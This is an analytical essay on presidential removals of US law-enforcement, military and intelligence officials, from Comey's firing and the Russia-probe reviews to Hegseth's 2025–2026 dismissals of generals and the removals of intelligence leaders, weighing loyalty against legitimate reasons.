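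Comey testified that Trump had earlier asked him for loyalty and urged him to drop an investigation of Michael Flynn, the former national security adviser. Trump denied both. Even without Comey's testimony, Trump's own statement makes the Rosenstein memo look like a pretext. The firing did not end the inquiry, since Rosenstein appointed Mueller as special counsel eight days later. Trump then told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed, but McGahn did not do it. The Senate confirmed Christopher Wray, a former senior Justice Department official, as FBI director by 92 to 5, and Wray kept the job for the rest of Trump's term.

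The removals of 2020 met less resistance. In February an intelligence official told members of the House that Russia preferred Trump in the coming election. Trump was angry with the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, a retired admiral, and within days replaced him with Richard Grenell, the ambassador to Germany. Maguire's acting term was due to end in March, so Trump had to decide who would fill the post. But Grenell was an outspoken supporter with no background in intelligence, and he was eligible to be acting DNI only because the Senate had confirmed him as an ambassador.

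On April 3, 2020, Trump told Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, because he had lost confidence in him. In 2019 Atkinson had judged a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, and the congressional inquiry that followed led to Trump's first impeachment. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress. Trump gave the notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not do his job during those 30 days. The next day Trump complained to reporters that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress.

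Atkinson's removal is the clearest loyalty case of the group. Trump said he removed Atkinson for an action that the inspector general law required. In 2022 Congress tightened the rule by requiring presidents to give detailed reasons for removing an inspector general, but it did not limit which reasons are acceptable.

### The case that the agencies worked against Trump

Trump and his supporters argue that the agencies were political before he removed anyone, and that they had targeted him. Much of the evidence comes from the FBI's Russia investigation, code-named Crossfire Hurricane. The bureau opened it on July 31, 2016, after the Australian government passed on a remark by George Papadopoulos, a Trump campaign adviser. He had suggested to an Australian diplomat that Russia could help the campaign by anonymously releasing material damaging to Clinton.

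The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, his Senate testimony on the review, Horowitz (2019) said the FBI had enough information to open its investigation of the Trump campaign under its own low threshold. He found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias had influenced the decision. Peter Strzok, an FBI official who had sent text messages hostile to Trump, took part in the decision, but his superior, Bill Priestap, made it after days of discussion among senior officials. Horowitz was troubled that the FBI could investigate a presidential campaign without first consulting anyone at the Justice Department.

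His findings on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, were much harsher. In August 2016 FBI lawyers thought it a "close call" whether they had enough evidence for a surveillance order. In September the team received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer hired by an investigative firm that was working for the Clinton campaign's lawyers. The reports led the FBI to apply for the order, and the surveillance court approved the application in October and three renewals in 2017.

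Horowitz counted 7 significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. The FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI strong reasons to doubt Steele's reports, and the team left this out of all three renewals. The court hears only the government's side, so nobody else could point out the omissions. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. In 2020 the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two orders were invalid.

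Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had made their errors intentionally, but he said that he had received no satisfactory explanation for them. Attorney General William Barr had assigned a prosecutor, John Durham, to examine the investigators' conduct. In *Report on Matters Related to Intelligence Activities and Investigations*, Durham (2023) thought it "highly likely" that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing belief, had played a significant part in the errors.

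Durham argued that the FBI should have questioned the Australian tip before opening a full investigation, because the bureau had no verified intelligence of a conspiracy between the campaign and Russia. The FBI never corroborated any substantive allegation in Steele's reports, even after offering him $1 million or more for proof. Steele's main source, Igor Danchenko, described his information as "rumor and speculation". The FBI had once investigated Danchenko as a possible Russian agent, and it later paid him as an informant without resolving that suspicion.

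Durham also compared the FBI's treatment of the two candidates. When foreign governments seemed to be targeting Clinton's campaign, the bureau moved cautiously and arranged for officials to warn her. It gave Trump no such warning about the Australian tip. It also opened no inquiry into intelligence that Clinton had approved a plan to tie Trump to Russia, although the CIA's director had briefed President Obama on it. This last example is weaker because Durham himself judged that emails supporting the story were probably composites of messages that Russian spies had hacked. He wrote this in a secret appendix, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman released in 2025.

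Durham also compared the Page applications with other surveillance applications, which helps in judging whether the errors in the Page case were ordinary sloppiness. An audit of 29 other applications found 209 errors, but the government considered only 4 of them material, compared with 17 in the four Page applications. Durham noted that the audit had not looked for omitted facts, which were a major problem in the Page case, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They still suggest that the Page applications were unusually bad.

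Durham won only one conviction, Clinesmith's guilty plea. Juries acquitted both Danchenko and Michael Sussmann, a Clinton campaign lawyer charged with lying to the FBI. Axios' *Special counsel Durham blasts FBI's Trump-Russia investigation* (2023) noted that Durham brought no high-level charges and found no sign of what Trump had called "the crime of the century". According to PolitiFact, he did not conclude that the FBI should have ignored the allegations altogether. He was not assigned to decide whether Trump's campaign had done anything wrong, and Mueller had already reported in 2019 that his own investigation did not establish a conspiracy with Russia.

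Neither Horowitz nor Durham found an order from the Obama White House to target Trump. The FBI kept the Russia investigation quiet before the election, while Comey announced on October 28, 2016 that the bureau was looking at new emails in the Clinton case. If the bureau had wanted to defeat Trump, it would probably have done the opposite. The evidence supports the charge that people too ready to believe the worst of Trump seriously misused surveillance powers, but not the charge that the FBI's leaders plotted to decide the election.

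The FBI had announced dozens of corrective actions long before Durham finished, according to WHYY's *Prosecutor ends probe of FBI’s Trump-Russia investigation with harsh criticism*. In February 2020 Barr also required the attorney general's written approval before the FBI could investigate a presidential candidate. That rule would have prevented the bureau from opening Crossfire Hurricane on its own authority, but it also gives a president's appointee a veto over investigations of that president's campaign. Durham favored a different safeguard, a career official assigned to challenge each step of a politically sensitive case.

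The other main piece of evidence is a letter by former intelligence officials. In October 2020 the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Five days later Clapper, Hayden, Panetta and colleagues wrote in *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails* (2020) that the emails' arrival had "all the classic earmarks" of a Russian information operation. Fifty-one former officials signed by name, including five former directors or acting directors of the CIA. They said they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement. Biden left out these qualifications three days later, when he told a debate audience that the former officials had called the accusation a Russian plan.

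As far as anyone has been able to show, the signers' suspicion was wrong. John Ratcliffe, then DNI, said on the day of the letter that no intelligence supported their suspicion, and federal prosecutors used data from the laptop as evidence against Hunter Biden in 2024.

The letter's origins were also partisan. The House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees' *The Intelligence Community 51* (2024), a report by the committees' Republican staff, says that Antony Blinken, then a Biden campaign official, called Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director. Morell testified that the call "triggered" his intent to write the letter, and he emailed other signers that he wanted to give Biden a talking point for the debate. Morell and at least one other signer were CIA contractors at the time. Morell told the committees that it would be inappropriate for a current contractor to take part in politics.

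The committees' staff called the letter a "blatant political operation", which fairly describes how Morell organized it. Their evidence that the CIA itself took part is weaker. The agency's review board cleared the text in about six hours, but the board was responsible only for checking for classified information, and the CIA's director, Gina Haspel, was a Trump appointee. Some CIA employees complained to one another about the letter when it came out. Nearly all the signers were private citizens using old titles, so the letter did not use an agency's powers. But it gave Trump a grievance that many people outside his party could understand, and he cited it in 2025 when he began to punish and remove intelligence officials.

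## The removal of military commanders since 2025

On February 21, 2025, a month into his second term, Donald Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown had served about 16 months of a four-year term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the Navy's top officer, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, and began replacing the services' top lawyers. Hegseth called Brown an "honorable man, not the right man for the moment" and warned that more dismissals would follow.

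The table lists the best-known departures through October 2026, except those of the generals who led the NSA and the DIA, whom the administration also fired in 2025. Most of the details come from Cook's *Hegseth fires top military planner* (2026), Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) and Axios' *The other regime change*.

| Date | Officer and post | Reason given or reported |
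|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Adm. Linda Fagan, Coast Guard commandant | Officially, "leadership deficiencies" and "operational failures" |
| February 2025 | Gen. Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No specific failure; Hegseth had wanted him out over diversity policies |
| February 2025 | Adm. Lisa Franchetti, chief of naval operations | None given; Hegseth had reportedly called her a "DEI hire" |
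| February 2025 | Gen. James Slife, Air Force vice chief | No specific failure |
| February 2025 | Lt. Gens. Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | Hegseth did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" |
| February 2025 | Lt. Gen. Jennifer Short, senior military assistant to the secretary | None reported |
| April 2025 | Vice Adm. Shoshana Chatfield, representative to NATO's Military Committee | Officially, "loss of confidence in her ability to lead" |
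| August 2025 | Vice Adm. Nancy Lacore, Navy Reserve; Rear Adm. Milton Sands, Naval Special Warfare | None reported |
| August 2025 | Gen. David Allvin, Air Force chief of staff | Retired early; the Pentagon reportedly planned to ask him to |
| Autumn 2025 | Lt. Gen. Joseph McGee, chief planner of the Joint Staff | Months of reported clashes with Hegseth |
| October 2025 | Adm. Alvin Holsey, Southern Command | None reported; left early, during strikes on alleged drug boats |
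| April 2026 | Gen. Randy George, Army chief of staff | None given; two officials told Axios of clashing personalities |
| April 2026 | Gen. David Hodne, Army training and transformation; Maj. Gen. William Green, Army chaplains | None reported; Hegseth had criticized the chaplaincy |
| July 2026 | Gen. Christopher Donahue, Army forces in Europe and Africa | Hegseth reportedly opposed extending his career |
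| October 2026 | Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, chief planner of the Joint Staff | An anonymous source cited a lack of confidence |

The 2026 dismissals came during a war with Iran, which the United States had attacked on February 28. About five weeks after the attack, Hegseth told George to step down and gave no reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sylvia lost his job while the administration was considering whether to resume operations against Iran. He was the second chief planner to lose the post in little more than a year.

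George's deputy, General James Mingus, had already left early. Before Mingus announced he was leaving, Trump nominated Lieutenant General Christopher LaNeve, Hegseth's former senior military assistant, to replace him.

Two civilian departures also strengthened Hegseth's hold on the forces. The secretaries of the Army and Navy run their services and review the lists of officers due for promotion, though they do not command troops. Navy Secretary John Phelan left in April 2026, reportedly fired. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned on August 31 after months of friction with Hegseth. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in *Reed Statement on Army Secretary Dan Driscoll Resignation* that the Army now lacked both its top civilian and its top uniformed leader. Trump had appointed both men himself, so their exits are hard to explain as the removal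 of holdovers from the Biden administration.

### Blocked promotions and the count

Hegseth has also blocked promotions of lower-ranking officers. In March 2026 he stopped the promotions of four Army officers to one-star general, two of them Black and two of them women (NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026)). In June *The New York Times* reported that he had struck at least seven Navy officers, including every woman, from a promotion list chosen by a board of senior admirals. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth 'Axed Female and Black Admirals'* (2026) summarizes that report and adds that he then pressed the Navy to speed up the promotion of his military aide. According to Just Security's *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*, other reporting put the number of Navy officers as high as nine, and the *Wall Street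 Journal* found that he had blocked nine Air Force officers and delayed dozens more.

Blocking a promotion attracts less attention than firing a four-star general, but it may matter more in the long run because a president in the 2030s will choose senior commanders from the colonels and Navy captains of 2026. Congress anticipated the problem to some degree in its defense law for fiscal year 2026, which requires notice to Congress when the president or the secretary removes a name from a selection board's report for any reason except misconduct. In a July 2026 letter from Senator Booker's office, a group of senators questioned the criteria and the legal authority for the removals.

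Published counts of the people affected run from 13 to more than 80 because news organizations count different things:

- Axios named 13 officers who had been removed or had retired by April 2026.
- CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counts at least 20 people, including civilian leaders and people who resigned.
- The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) counted at least two dozen generals and admirals fired or sidelined by November 2025.
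- *The Washington Post* counted more than two dozen dismissals by September 2026, and at least 45 officers had lost their places on promotion lists that year, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026).
- *The New York Times* reached more than 80 that September by adding blocked promotions to firings. It put this at about 10 percent of the top ranks, in an article that appears as The San Juan Daily Star's *Hegseth targets 7 more officers as his frustrated Army secretary quits*.

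The best figure for removals from command is "more than two dozen", plus Sylvia. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 850 generals and admirals, but the removals are concentrated at the top. At least ten four-star officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force left early between February 2025 and July 2026, and only 36 four-star officers were serving in June 2025. By September 2026, only two of the service chiefs Hegseth inherited were still in office.

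### The military lawyers

The judge advocates general (JAGs) are the top uniformed lawyers of their services. They oversee the military justice system, and they and the lawyers under them advise commanders on whether orders are lawful. Troops must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. An officer who refuses an order on his own judgment therefore takes a serious risk, but a lawyer's opinion that the order is unlawful can help him justify refusing it.

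The former Navy lawyer who criticized the firings in Just Security had earlier flown combat aircraft over Iraq. He recalled asking his carrier group's lawyer about scenarios in advance because he would have only seconds to decide in the air. JAGs also advise on when the military may operate inside the United States, which is the advice that would matter most if a president tried to use troops against domestic opponents.

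Accounts differ on whether Hegseth fired two of these lawyers or three. He asked for new nominees for the Army, Navy and Air Force posts, so Just Security counted three. Cook lists only Berger and Plummer because the Navy post was vacant at the time.

Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of two services and has not pointed to any advice of theirs that was wrong. He has called military lawyers "jagoffs". A milder version of his complaint is reasonable, since a lawyer's job is to say what the law permits, and an overcautious one can turn his own preferences into rules. The law protects a JAG's independent advice but does not stop a secretary from replacing the JAG, so the protection is easy to get around.

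Commanders most need independent legal advice on operations like the strikes on alleged drug boats, which had killed more than 200 people by September 2026. That advice is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the new lawyers have been more permissive than their predecessors would have been.

### The cut of one fifth

On May 5, 2025, Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to cut at least 20 percent of active-duty four-star posts and 20 percent of the generals in the National Guard. A further 10 percent of generals and admirals would go when the Pentagon redrew its combatant commands, according to the text in Seapower (2025). The Associated Press calculated that the active-duty cuts would remove about nine four-star posts and 80 others (OPB (2025)). Defense One (2025) noted that Hegseth did not specify whether to abolish posts or lower their rank. The Pentagon had not released a final list of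 posts by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026).

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that the cut would be 20 percent overall. News reports differed on whether this cut had already been made. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that he had told the services to double the earlier 10 percent cut in roughly 800 posts and to finish by January 1, 2027. CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* reported that the Pentagon had already eliminated about one in five generals and admirals, through firings or cuts to posts.

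The confusion began with Hegseth's own remarks, which The Stochastic Parrot's *Hegseth's 20 Percent* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, quotes from CBS. He said that "number crunchers" thought he had fired 10 percent of generals and admirals, and then added a 10 percent reduction in posts. The two figures cannot be added to make 20 percent, because firing a general leaves his post open for a successor. The first figure is also doubtful, because it matches the *Times* figure, which includes officers who missed a promotion but kept their jobs.

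The number of serving generals and admirals rose slightly between June 2025 and July 2026. The military had 838 in June 2025 and 848 that September, just under the legal maximum of 857 (Congressional Research Service). By July 2026 it had 851, according to figures that the Stochastic Parrot collected. Removing a fifth would cut about 170 and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026).

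So Hegseth had ordered the cut but not carried it out when he gave the speech. Whether he has done so since is unknown. On December 1, with a month left, neither his office nor the services would tell Defense One about their progress (Myers, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, 2026).

Hegseth can make most of these cuts without Congress, which sets a maximum number of generals but lets the executive branch go lower. The method of selection therefore matters a great deal. Hegseth has published nothing like the scoring system Stansfield Turner used for his cuts at the CIA in 1977, and 170 unexplained departures could include many political ones.

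### The case for the removals

Hegseth's supporters can first point to the president's clear legal right to choose his senior officers, and none of the critics' arguments depends on denying it. Trump also campaigned against diversity programs in the military and won, and a president is entitled to generals who will end a policy he was elected to end.

The argument that the US military has too many generals is stronger than its critics usually admit. The country had 36 four-star officers for a force of 2.66 million in 1965, and 41 for a force of 1.28 million in 2024. Over the same period, the share of generals and admirals in the force rose by about 40 percent. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Obama, complained in 2010 that as many as 30 layers of hierarchy could separate him from the officer working on a problem. Congress ordered the elimination of 110 general and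 admiral posts in its defense law for 2017, and the members who negotiated that law thought another 10 percent cut might be appropriate. Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025) quotes Hegseth as saying that he had worked with the Joint Chiefs on the plan for the cut and did not mean it to punish anyone.

There are reasonable objections to Hegseth's position. Each service needs one chief however many troops it has, allied operations require senior officers who can deal with their foreign counterparts, and the new space and cyber commands need leaders too. Reed objected to "arbitrary percentages" with no analysis behind them. But these are ordinary disagreements about management, and Hegseth's position is respectable.

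It does not explain the firings, however. Federal law requires a chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a chief of naval operations, so removing Brown and Franchetti could not eliminate either post.

### The critics' case

Critics point first to the lack of explanation. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that nobody had explained the removal of Brown or Franchetti. Nine months later, *Hegseth Is Purging Military Leaders With Little Explanation* (Jaffe, Schmitt and Cooper, in the *Times*) found that most of the later removals were also unexplained. The 20 current and former officials interviewed for the article described the firings as unpredictable and said that many went against the advice of senior officers who had served in combat with the people removed.

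Removing officers without explanation can affect the advice that others give. Officers who don't know why a colleague lost his job can't tell which mistake to avoid, and they may decide that the safest course is never to contradict the secretary. McGee reportedly clashed with Hegseth before being removed, which would encourage that conclusion, particularly in his successor, Sylvia, who then lost the same job. Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat and former Marine, drew a similar inference about the 2025 order to cut posts, which he called "a formal framework to fire all the generals who disagree with him" in Fortune (2025).

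Critics also see a pattern of race and gender in the removals. Four of the 16 officers on Cook's list are women, in a corps that is overwhelmingly male, and the first women to lead the Navy and the Coast Guard were both removed within five weeks of the inauguration. Hegseth had questioned in a book whether Brown got his job because of merit or race. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a generally hawkish think tank, told The Washington Times (2025) that the women Hegseth had relieved were fully qualified. The Pentagon denies that race or gender influenced any decision.

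The firings alone would not prove much, because most of the people removed were men and lists of prominent departures are a poor statistical sample. The promotion lists are stronger evidence because boards of senior officers had already judged those candidates on merit. The Navy's board is unlikely to have missed a disqualifying fault in every woman on its list.

The diversity argument is also weak because officers who ran diversity programs under Biden were carrying out the lawful policy of an elected president, as they were supposed to. The same obedience would have led them to close the programs under Trump. Hegseth replied in his September 2026 speech that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer work there. He would have had good grounds for firing any who resisted Trump's orders, but he has not publicly identified one who did.

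### Earlier dismissals and the five tests

Truman had a specific reason for firing MacArthur in 1951, as did Obama for removing McChrystal in 2010. *Rolling Stone* had quoted McChrystal and his aides mocking senior civilian officials, and Obama said publicly that this conduct undermined civilian control of the military. He replaced McChrystal with McChrystal's own superior, General David Petraeus. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's chief of staff and its civilian secretary after an investigation into the careless handling of nuclear weapons.

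Some commanders removed before 2025 were not at fault. *American Civil–Military Relations and Presidential Power of Removal* (Snyder, 2022) counts George W. Bush's replacement of General Peter Pace as chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the Iraq war among the notable cases. Pace had done nothing wrong, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said openly that he wanted to avoid a bitter confirmation hearing. In 2009 Gates also replaced the commander in Afghanistan, General David McKiernan, because he thought the war needed fresh thinking. These cases show that a president may remove a blameless general and that giving a reason is easy, which makes the silence since 2025 harder to excuse.

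The removals since 2025 do badly on the tests set out at the start, though some do worse than others. Officials gave reasons, though brief ones, for removing Fagan and Chatfield. For most of the others, the Pentagon has documented no failure, and Hegseth often overrode the officers who knew the person's work.

The successors are a mixed group. General Dan Caine, who replaced Brown, had a distinguished career as a pilot and staff officer, but he had retired as a three-star general without holding any of the posts that legally qualify an officer to be chairman. Trump had to waive the requirement to appoint him, although several serving commanders met it. Trump also liked to tell a story in which Caine put on a "Make America Great Again" hat and said he would kill for Trump. Caine has reportedly denied wearing the hat. Trump's fondness for the story is better evidence of what he wanted in a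 chairman than of Caine's character. LaNeve, who rose from Hegseth's office to the Army's second-ranking post, is a simpler case of a leader promoting his own people.

The new commanders' conduct has been less informative so far, because they have carried out the president's policies in Iran, Venezuela and the Caribbean, as an elected president is entitled to expect. An order to use troops for a partisan purpose would be a clearer test.

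On this evidence, the firings and blocked promotions amount to a loyalty purge, but personal loyalty to Trump explains only part of it. Many of the officers seem to have been fired or denied promotion because Hegseth associated them with the previous administration's views or did not get on with them. Driscoll's and Phelan's departures also fit that explanation. A faction inside an agency can therefore form around the department's head as well as the president, and the president may tolerate it as long as it serves him. Hegseth announced in the same Quantico speech that he would create a four-star command for autonomous and robotic weapons. Its commander will have no more protection from removal than George or Donahue had.

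Congress has responded mainly by asking for explanations. By July 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees had both approved bills that would require written notice within five days when the secretary removes a general or admiral from an important post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee's bill would also require a detailed justification within 30 days. Neither bill would limit the acceptable reasons for a removal, and the 2022 law on inspectors general doesn't either.

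## The removal of intelligence leaders since 2025

The Trump administration has removed intelligence officials for more varied reasons than it has removed generals. Some lost their posts after producing a finding that Trump disliked, and others after a political activist accused them of disloyalty. Many more left in reorganizations that the administration defended as a way to cut waste. In some cases these reasons overlapped.

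### The National Security Council

The removals began in the White House. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) combines advice from diplomats, the military and the intelligence agencies before the president makes a decision. Most are career officials on loan from those agencies for a year or two. On January 22, 2025, the third day of Trump's second term, the White House sent about 160 of them back. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, wanted to be sure that everyone at the White House was committed to Trump's "America First" agenda, according to *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025).

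Presidents may choose their own White House staff, but they have usually replaced it more slowly. Curlee (2026), a former head of the council's intelligence staff who lost her job that April, points out in *The Purge* that Trump kept about 50 of Obama's officials in 2017, and that most of Trump's career staff stayed on for weeks or months under Biden. Trump had reason to be warier the second time, since officials on loan to the council had become whistleblowers in the Ukraine affair. But sending 160 people home because of what a few had lawfully done five years earlier was a test of loyalty rather than performance.

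On April 2, Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who has promoted conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks, met Trump in the Oval Office and gave him a list of national security officials she considered disloyal. Vice President JD Vance, Waltz, the White House chief of staff and the head of the White House personnel office also attended. Within two days the White House had removed at least ten NSC staff, according to Reuters' *US far-right activist raises loyalty test that could deepen purge*.

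The firings settled a dispute within Trump's coalition. None of the fired officials were holdovers from the Biden administration. They included the senior directors for technology and for legislative affairs, whom Trump's own team had appointed, and Curlee describes the senior directors who lost their jobs as conservative Republicans. Loomer had complained that Waltz relied too much on "neocons", meaning the party's hawkish wing, and that he had left her out of the vetting.

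Trump played down Loomer's role. He said she had recommended some people for jobs, and that he listened to everybody and then decided for himself. But he also told reporters that his White House was always letting go of people, including those who "may have loyalties to somebody else". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the committees that oversee the military and the intelligence agencies, said the firings raised eyebrows. Lee and colleagues also report that a week earlier, the White House personnel office had fired a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles shortly after Loomer posted about him.

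Trump removed Waltz and his deputy on May 1, and dozens more staff left with them. Waltz had set up a group chat on the messaging app Signal where officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen, and had accidentally added a journalist. That mistake was a legitimate reason to replace him, but not his staff. Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over as acting national security adviser. By June the council had fewer than 50 policy experts, down from 186 at the end of Biden's term. Congress had capped this staff at 200 in its defense law for 2017 because it thought Obama's council was too large, but it never set a minimum.

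Curlee blames the cuts to the NSC staff for failures in the 2026 war with Iran, such as the lack of a plan for Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipments. Her account weakens this claim, because the Joint Chiefs had warned Trump that Iran might close the strait. A larger staff could have made the departments prepare for a closure but could not have made Trump heed the warning. Her evidence about the motive for the cuts is stronger. The office of Stephen Miller, Trump's homeland security adviser, grew while the NSC shrank, so the White House was not simply trying to run a smaller staff.

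### The National Security Agency

Loomer's list also included leaders of the NSA. On April 3, the day after her meeting, the administration fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command. It moved his civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble, to a job in the Pentagon's intelligence office.

Loomer confirmed to Nakashima, Strobel and Schaffer (2025) that she had urged Trump to dismiss Haugh. Her reason was that General Mark Milley had "handpicked" him. Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 2023 and later called Trump "fascist to the core". Myre (2025) reports in *Trump fires National Security Agency chief Gen. Timothy Haugh* that Loomer also called Noble a "Trump hater" who had promoted diversity programs.

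Haugh's connection to Milley is very thin evidence of disloyalty. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is expected to advise on senior appointments, but the president and the defense secretary make the decisions. Hundreds of officers worked with Milley or rose during his career, and the same reasoning would make all of them suspect. Haugh earned his third star during Trump's first term and led cyber operations against Russian interference in the 2018 elections. In CBS News' *Ousted NSA head Gen. Tim Haugh on his firing*, he said he was "absolutely not" disloyal.

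The administration never gave a different reason. The Pentagon's spokesman only thanked Haugh for decades of service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. NSA directors have no fixed term but usually serve three or four years, according to WRVO (2025), and Haugh had served 14 months. Reported discussions at the time about splitting the NSA from Cyber Command, which might have called for new leaders, explain little about his removal because the two organizations still share one head.

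Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees condemned Haugh's firing, and most Republicans kept quiet. Representative Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cyber operations, was an exception. In Roll Call's *Democrats criticize Trump's firing of National Security Agency director*, he called Haugh an outstanding leader and said the removal had set back the country's cyber and signals intelligence work. Haugh had been due to testify to a Senate subcommittee the following week.

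Lieutenant General William Hartman, Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command, became acting head of both Cyber Command and the NSA until 2026, when General Joshua Rudd, whose background was in special operations, became the permanent head. Hartman was an obvious and qualified choice, which suggests that nobody had planned to put a loyalist in charge of the NSA. Trump seems instead to have acted on an accusation without thinking much about the succession. That is still alarming, because a person with no public office, security role or evidence had apparently helped get the head of the NSA removed in a day.

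The NSA's ordinary staff shrank as well. Press reports in May 2025 put the planned cut at up to 2,000 civilian jobs. The exact size of the NSA's workforce is secret, so outsiders can't tell what share of it this was. They also can't tell which offices lost the most people.

### Two unwelcome assessments

The National Intelligence Council is a small group of senior analysts within ODNI who write the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. In late January 2025, Miller asked it to assess Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The council reported in February that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang. On March 15 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The act covers citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so his legal case depended on the Venezuelan government directing the gang. Five days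 later *The New York Times* reported that the agencies had found otherwise.

Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, then told the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. Kent wanted a new version by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he emailed a group of intelligence officials that they needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS [the president]", Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported.

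Kent's first request may have an innocent explanation. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* notes that a month had passed since the first assessment, and that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had interviewed detained migrants in the meantime. Officials often ask analysts to look again when new information comes in. This would not explain Kent's April 3 email, in which he said the purpose was to protect his superiors. ODNI called the *Times* story about the emails "false and fabricated". Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) stated that the Senate Intelligence Committee had received copies of the emails.

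The analysts kept their conclusion in the final memo of April 7, writing that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang, as quoted by the Miami Herald. They included a partial dissent by the FBI, whose analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. That claim came from detained migrants, who most of the other agencies thought had a motive to lie. The text of the memo, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), adds that the gang's small, scattered cells made it "highly unlikely" that the gang was smuggling migrants on a large scale.

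ODNI released the memo in early May in response to a public records request. About a week later Gabbard fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Her office said, without giving examples, that the two opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. It also presented the firings as a step to end the "politicization" of intelligence. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence the staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on pleasing the president.

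This is the best-documented loyalty case at the intelligence agencies since 2025. Unlike in the disputes over Robert Gates and Iraq's weapons, an official pressured the analysts in writing and stated the purpose. The analysts refused, and their leaders lost their jobs within six weeks. Gabbard also moved the council and the staff who prepare the President's Daily Brief out of CIA buildings and into her own.

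The removal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the DIA, is harder to interpret. On June 22, 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had "obliterated" them. A preliminary DIA assessment that soon leaked to the press described the sites as badly damaged but not destroyed, which infuriated Trump. Hegseth fired Kruse on August 22.

Most news reports tied the firing to the assessment. But the anonymous sources in Military Times (2025) confirmed only that Hegseth had fired Kruse, and The Jerusalem Post noted that the exact reason was unclear. Officials spoke of a "loss of confidence", according to Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025). The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees received no reason. When CBS News asked about the firing, the Pentagon's spokesman said all senior military leaders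 serve at the pleasure of Trump and Hegseth.

The assessment was probably the main cause of Kruse's removal, but there is some doubt because Hegseth waited two months and on the same day removed two admirals who had nothing to do with the assessment. A leak from the DIA could also have justified replacing its director, but nobody publicly blamed Kruse for it. An early damage estimate can be wrong even if everyone did their job well. The DIA's staff will have assumed that the assessment was the main cause, and the effect on the next unwelcome estimate depends on what they believe. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration was treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". Kruse's civilian deputy, Christine Bordine, became acting director.

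### Gabbard's cuts at ODNI

Gabbard removed far more people through reorganization than through firings like Collins's. In August 2025 she announced a plan, ODNI 2.0, to cut the office's staff nearly in half by the end of September. MeriTalk reported that more than 500 people had already left. The plan moved the main work of three centers into other parts of ODNI. These centers covered foreign influence, weapons proliferation and biological threats, and cyber threats.

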